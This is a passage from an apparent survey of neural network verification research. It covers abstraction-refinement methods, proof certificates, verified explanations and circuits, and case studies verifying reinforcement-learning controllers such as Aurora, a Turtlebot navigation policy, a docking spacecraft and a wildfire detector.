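Merging neurons raises the output, so the threshold in the query can sometimes rise too. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input x between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons. The output is 34x, which is at most 714, and the query is whether it can exceed 800. Merging the two neurons changes the output to 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. The 2020 method would get a spurious counterexample and have to undo the merge. But the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 above the original, so the solver can check whether it exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486 instead. It can't, so the result is UNSAT and no refinement is necessary.

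The example also shows a limitation, because the bound of 714 is already below 800 and so settles the original query without any merging. Bounds alone are enough whenever the program raises the threshold and then gets UNSAT. The program raises the threshold c by L − U, where L is a lower bound on the merged output and U is an upper bound on the original output. UNSAT means that the merged output, which is at least L, never exceeds c + L − U. U therefore cannot be greater than c, so the original output cannot exceed c either. Raising the threshold can still help with SAT queries by excluding spurious counterexamples. For UNSAT queries, the gain may come largely from calculating bounds on the original network, which the 2020 method did not do.

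Cohen and colleagues compared the new method with the 2020 one, but not with Marabou on its own. They used the ACAS Xu networks and three digit classifiers with 144, 320 and 224 hidden neurons. The new method finished 2,674 robustness queries, and the older one finished 1,618. On the 224-neuron network, however, the new method finished fewer queries than the older one, 529 against 595.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the older method did surprisingly badly. It finished only 397 of the 900 ACAS Xu queries within two hours. In the residual reasoning study, it had timed out on 116 of 900 robustness queries, although the networks and time limit were the same. Cohen and his co-authors do not explain the difference.

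### Proofs that cover the simplification

A proof certificate from Marabou covers only the network that Marabou solved. If Marabou solved a simplified network, a bug in the merging step could still make the answer wrong for the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second part to the proof. The first part shows that the query on the simplified network is UNSAT, and the second shows that this result carries over to the original.

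They work out the second part for CORA, a verification tool that simplifies networks differently from the 2020 method. CORA removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could contribute. In the paper's example, two of the removed neurons are always 0, and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. A checker can recalculate such intervals one layer at a time, and Marabou can handle them as pairs of inequalities.

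The team expects these proofs to be smaller than ordinary certificates because the simplified network has fewer neurons. They describe the project as work in progress and had not implemented or tested it. The project also does not cover the 2020 method's merging rule.

### An independent approach

At about the same time, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi developed another merging method, *DeepAbstract* (2020). It groups neurons that give similar values on a set of sample inputs, keeps one neuron from each group, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. The smaller network's output may be higher or lower than the original's, so a proof carries over to the original only if a separate calculation shows that the error is small enough.

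DeepAbstract tested neuron merging on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. Without merging, the verifier DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% fewer neurons, the whole process took 36 minutes and gave proofs for 195 images. With 19.4% fewer, DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the smaller network, but none of those proofs carried over to the original network. DeepAbstract had no refinement step to recover from this.

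Ashok and colleagues pointed out that the Jerusalem group had tested its method only on the small ACAS Xu networks. They also argued that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of outputs. But Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz considered the number of neurons added for multiple outputs negligible in typical cases.

### Explanations with guarantees

The group has since used abstraction-refinement to explain a network's decisions. An explanation here is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the classification even if the other features change within a given range. It is minimal if removing any one feature breaks that guarantee. The standard method tries to remove each pixel in turn and runs a verification query each time, so a 28 × 28 image requires 784 queries.

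Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, run these queries on simplified networks, using CORA for both merging and verification. One example has three input features and two classes. With only feature 3 fixed, the simplified network's scores lie between 4 and 28 for class 1 and between 17 and 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that class 2 always scores higher. After one refinement, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that fixing feature 3 alone is sufficient to guarantee class 2.

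The method took 41% less time than the standard one on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 36% less on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and 56% less on traffic signs (GTSRB). It is still slow, averaging about 20 minutes per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly three hours on GTSRB. Two popular methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, were usually faster, but at most 25% of their explanations on any dataset were sufficient.

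### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task, and usually test a circuit on sample inputs while holding the rest of the network at constant values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. They place the network and the circuit side by side with the same input and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. Their program removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

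They compared this with the same search using samples instead of proofs. The verifier was α,β-CROWN. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, which included TaxiNet, a dataset for aircraft taxiing.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average components, sampling / proof | Average time, sampling / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
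| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs held throughout the region because the program accepts only circuits that do. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components the reliable ones needed. Finding circuits with proofs took thousands of times longer than sampling.

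Removing components one at a time does not always give the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which one component outputs x2, two others both output x1, and the circuit combines all three with "exclusive or". The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the result is x2. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. The team proves that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, there are no cases like this, where a removal breaks the circuit and a further removal repairs it. They also identify conditions that guarantee that adding components is safe. One is that the circuit must work for a range of values in the rest of the network, not just one set of constants.

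The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted this paper for 2026, along with *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, which Hadad and colleagues cite. Most of the team behind the 2025 explanation method co-wrote the second paper, as did Jan Křetínský, who co-developed DeepAbstract.

None of these studies reports a proof or a statistical estimate for a large language model. The main experiments on explanations and circuits all use image networks. Bassan and colleagues discuss extending their method to language, and Hadad's team suggests probabilistic and statistical guarantees as future work. Both teams acknowledge that verification tools cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models well.

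## Case studies of controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Each ACAS Xu proof covered a single piece of advice, based on sensor readings from one moment. A controller in use makes many such decisions in a row, and the sequence can go wrong even if each decision looks reasonable. Katz's group has studied this problem since 2019 in networks trained by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), including controllers for internet traffic, a small robot and a simulated spacecraft.

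In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), a neural network takes the state of its environment as input, outputs an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected total reward. Because this is an average, a network can earn high rewards and still fail badly in situations that are rare in training.

### Why many decisions are harder to verify than one

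Every action changes the network's next input. A query about k consecutive decisions therefore needs k copies of the network, with constraints between them that describe how the environment can respond to each action. The robot controller discussed below has 32 ReLUs, but a query about twelve consecutive decisions has 384, more than an ACAS Xu network has.

The properties also differ. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a wall. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its target. Only an endless run can violate it, so watching a robot wander for an hour does not prove a violation.

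### whiRL: from finding violations to proving properties

The group's first studies of deep reinforcement learning, done with Michael Schapira of the Hebrew University, dealt with networks that manage computer systems. These networks suit verification because they are fairly small and their inputs have a clear meaning, unlike the pixels of an image. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues published the earliest study, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, in 2019.

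One of these systems, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Sending too fast congests the network, so data arrives late or not at all. For each of its last ten rate changes, Aurora receives three statistics: how the delay was changing, how it compared with the lowest delay so far, and how the sending rate compared with the rate of arrival. These 30 inputs feed one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and a single output, which raises the rate if positive and lowers it if negative.

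*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presented whiRL 1.0, a tool that applies bounded model checking to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Starting from a permitted initial state, it links k copies of the network and uses a solver to search for a violation within k steps. This is a good way to find faults, but an UNSAT result doesn't rule out violations after step k.

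*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, which adds k-induction to prove properties of runs of unlimited length. Suppose the property is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent. The solver searches for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and the rate never rises. An endless run that violated the property would contain such a sequence, so if none exists, the property holds for runs of any length.

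One step is not enough here, because whiRL 1.0 had already found that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions. With two steps the solver returns UNSAT, so under these conditions Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions. For a safety property, the solver instead searches for k steps that end in a bad state, and a separate bounded search rules out violations near the start of a run.

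A SAT answer from k-induction may not indicate a real violation, because the sequence of states it finds could begin in a state that the system never reaches. whiRL 2.0 then increases k and tries again, alternating with bounded model checking, until it finds a proof or a real violation, or runs out of time. To reduce the search, it also requires consecutive inputs to agree where they overlap. Aurora's consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of statistics.

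The other two systems were Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. Pensieve had 25 inputs and chose among six resolutions. DeepRM managed ten processors and ten units of memory, with a queue of five jobs.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Conditions stay excellent: the rate eventually rises | proved with k = 2 in seconds |
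| Aurora | Conditions stay poor: the rate eventually falls | proved with k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | Conditions are excellent: the rate does not fall | refuted by whiRL 1.0 |
| Pensieve | Downloads go well: the resolution rises before the video ends | refuted by whiRL 1.0 |
| Pensieve | Downloads go badly: the resolution falls before the video ends | proved with k = 1 in about 20 minutes |
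| DeepRM | Everything is free and all jobs are small: waiting is not the top choice | proved by whiRL 1.0 |
| DeepRM | Nothing is free: waiting is the top choice | refuted by whiRL 1.0, for small and for large jobs |

Some of these properties are narrower than they sound. For Aurora, "poor conditions" means that data leaves at least twice as fast as it arrives while delays stay low, as happens in networks that can store little data in transit. The proof does not cover congestion with long delays. For Pensieve, the proof covers only cases where the last eight pieces of video all took equally long to download, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Pensieve can also satisfy the property without lowering the resolution, as long as it does not rank the highest one first.

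Amir and colleagues then generalized the DeepRM results by letting the level of free resources take any value. They proved within seconds that when all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting. DeepRM therefore never ranks waiting first in these situations, even when no resources are free. This means that the earlier counterexamples were not rare exceptions, and that the one property that held did so for the wrong reason.

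whiRL 2.0 can also search for invariants, conditions that separate the states a system can reach from the bad ones. The user chooses an output property and the relevant variables, and the program runs a binary search for the point where the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. For Aurora this took seconds and gave a limit on how sharply it can lower the rate in excellent conditions. A similar search found how far sending must outpace arrival before Aurora always slows down. The team ran it on several copies of Aurora that had earned similar rewards on the same training data. Some copies reacted to the proportion between the highest and lowest recent values and others to the values themselves, a difference that the rewards had not revealed.

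### The Turtlebot study

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose among many controllers for the same robot, a Turtlebot 3 that has to reach a target without a map. They presented the work in 2023 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. Each controller's network takes seven laser distance readings, spaced 30° apart, plus the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and three outputs, for a 5 cm step forward, a 30° turn left and a 30° turn right.

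The team trained networks with three standard algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). For each algorithm they used 52 random starting points and saved five networks from each, after different amounts of training. The resulting 780 policies (trained controllers) all had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one to another.

They then ran six queries on each policy, using Marabou with a 12-hour limit. Three tested whether the robot could step forward into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, although it had room to turn. The other three checked for endless loops of turning in place. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, returning to where it started. Since the policy always makes the same choice for the same input, the robot will repeat these turns forever. In a full cycle, it makes twelve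 30° turns in the same direction.

What the robot will sense after it moves is hard to predict without a map, so the team matched the turning angle to the angle between the lasers. After a right turn, six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new.

The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies failed each query.

| Query | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO | No answer, all algorithms |
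|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 | 0 |
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 | 0 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 | 0 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 | 1 |
| Full cycle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 | 233 |
| Full cycle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 | 218 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision query, and 778 failed at least one of the six queries. The two that passed all six were trained with PPO. One of them would move towards an obstacle just over 0.42 metres away, while the other needed a distance of about 0.88 metres, so the first would probably find shorter routes.

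Collision queries usually took seconds, alternating-loop queries minutes, and full-cycle queries hours. Amir and colleagues report that 9.6% of all queries timed out. Only full-cycle queries timed out, at a rate of about 29%. For DDQN, more than half of the full-cycle queries had no answer, so its low counts in the last two rows are weak evidence.

A SAT answer shows that some combination of readings leads to a collision, but not how often the policy would crash. The success rates in training suggest that many of these combinations are rare. The team counted a collision only if the score for moving forward exceeded the others by a set margin, which was larger than the gap between the top two scores in 75% of ordinary decisions. This excludes borderline cases but weakens the UNSAT answers, because a policy that passed could still move forward into a collision when the margin was smaller.

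The team compared verification with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favours the wrong action. On the collision queries, the attack found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126. The attack did best on Reinforce, with 671 of 761, and worst on DDQN, with 405 of 765. It made 40 steps from a single starting point per query, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap, though they could not prove that a violation does not exist.

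Finally, they ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that ones the verifier had flagged did collide or get stuck in loops. These trials show that the faults also occur outside the simulation, but do not measure how common they are in normal use.

### Shields

Choosing the best policy works only if at least one is good enough. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks, and none was safe for every input. The five best policies for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional task, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but Marabou found unsafe inputs for all five.

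A shield is a separate program that checks each action against a set of rules and replaces any action that breaks one. In Particle World, a shield prevented all the collisions that otherwise occurred in longer tests. It replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but because it had to check every one, computing time was 31 to 40 times that of the unshielded policy.

Corsi and his co-authors reduced this overhead by switching the shield off wherever they could prove that the policy was safe. A fast sampling program divides the input space into regions that look safe or unsafe. Marabou then checks the apparently safe regions, and any with a counterexample joins the unsafe group. This can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions, so another program merges them into fewer, larger ones. Merging may add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, which makes the shield run more often than necessary, but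 it never turns the shield off for an unsafe input.

| Task | Share of decisions checked | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The preparation took roughly one and a half to two and a half hours per policy for Particle World, and Marabou's proofs took up nearly all of that time. For Mapless Navigation, the team skipped those proofs to shorten the preparation, so the larger savings there come with only a probabilistic guarantee that the policy is safe while the shield is off.

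Earlier shields could handle only rules about true-or-false statements, such as "never turn left twice in a row". In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) extended them to rules about numbers. Their example has an input x and an output y, both whole numbers, and two rules:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
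- If x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x.

Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the network outputs 11 for the second input. The first rule requires y to be above 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value. The method turns each numerical comparison into a true-or-false variable and adds constraints that record which combinations are possible. Standard software can then construct the shield. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so one shield can serve many policies. But if the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does, no shield exists.

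### Barrier certificates for a spacecraft

Besides shields, which correct a finished policy, the Jerusalem group has worked with Barrett's group and GE Aerospace Research to train a controller together with a proof that it works. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied this to a simulated 12 kg spacecraft that must dock with another and fly more slowly the closer it gets. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion article, describes the same docking problem.

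Controllers trained in the ordinary way learned to dock the spacecraft but did not reliably keep to the speed limit. Each network flew 4,000 simulated flights, and one with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the limit only 5% of the time. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, far too many for a verifier that needs a copy of the network for each step. The spiral flight paths also made proof by induction difficult.

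The team therefore trained a second network, the certificate, which assigns a number V to every state. The controller is correct if three conditions hold for some α greater than β:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. Whenever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not arrived, the next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε.
3. V is at least α in every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling, so the spacecraft can never enter an unsafe state, where V would be higher. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually arrive. This proves safety and liveness, though the solver only has to check one step at a time.

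The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30. After each round of training, Marabou searched for states that broke the conditions, and the program added points near them to the training data. Two changes made this practical: fixing V in advance for the goal and the unsafe states, so that the network did not have to learn those values, and building a chain of controllers, each of which brings the spacecraft to a region that the next one can handle.

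Without either change, the method succeeded only once, for the smallest starting area, with each attempt limited to 12 hours. Fixing the values extended it to starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction. Using a chain of five controllers extended this to 11 metres and took about 5.7 hours.

### What a proof about a controller covers

All these proofs depend on a model of the environment. The docking proof uses simplified equations of motion and checks the spacecraft's state only at discrete time steps. The robot queries assume exact 30° turns and stationary obstacles. If the real system behaves differently, or if the written property omits something important, the proof may still be correct but does not guarantee what the user wanted.

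Katz, Isac and Wu helped write a partial reply, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025). The paper divides verifying a program that contains a neural network into three proofs. The first shows that the network has some numerical property. The second shows that this property implies a statement about real quantities, such as speeds and stopping distances. The third shows that this statement implies that the whole program is correct.

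Mistakes can occur in translating between the numbers a network uses and the real quantities they represent, a problem known as the embedding gap. For example, a user may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, then let the input range from 0 to 1 to keep the query simple. The solver can then return a counterexample at 0.97, which represents neither answer. The Vehicle language already lets users specify the translation along with the property, and generates the solver's query from both.

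Cordeiro and colleagues also describe an implementation gap between the network that the verifier analyses and the program that runs, caused for instance by rounding. Their ideal is a single programming language for the training, the properties and the network, which no existing tool provides. Such a language would catch translation errors, but measurements and physical tests would still be needed to check whether the equations fit a real spacecraft.

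### A wildfire detector for comparison

The same gap appears in systems without DRL. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) report on a joint project with Elbit Systems to verify an airborne wildfire detector. Its network compares two infrared images and gives a score for the presence of a fire. The score does not affect the network's next input, so verification needs only one copy of the network. The project used α,β-CROWN as its solver, not Marabou.

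The first property was that making a fire up to twice as intense never lowers its score below the original. Only one number varies in each query, and the solver settled all 2,011 queries within five minutes. The property held for 1,134 samples and failed for 877. Elbit's developers can use the failures to choose new training data.

The second property was that the detector still recognises a fire whatever the blur from the sensor. Here four numbers vary: two for the fire's position, one for the blur and one for the intensity. The solver proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, with a limit of four hours each. (The article also gives the number of queries as 1,698, but these results add up to 2,011.)

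The manufacturer's formula for blur was too complex for the solver, so the team trained a small network to imitate it. In tests, the network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified the network. The 548 proofs therefore apply to the network, and they hold for the real sensor only as far as the network is accurate.
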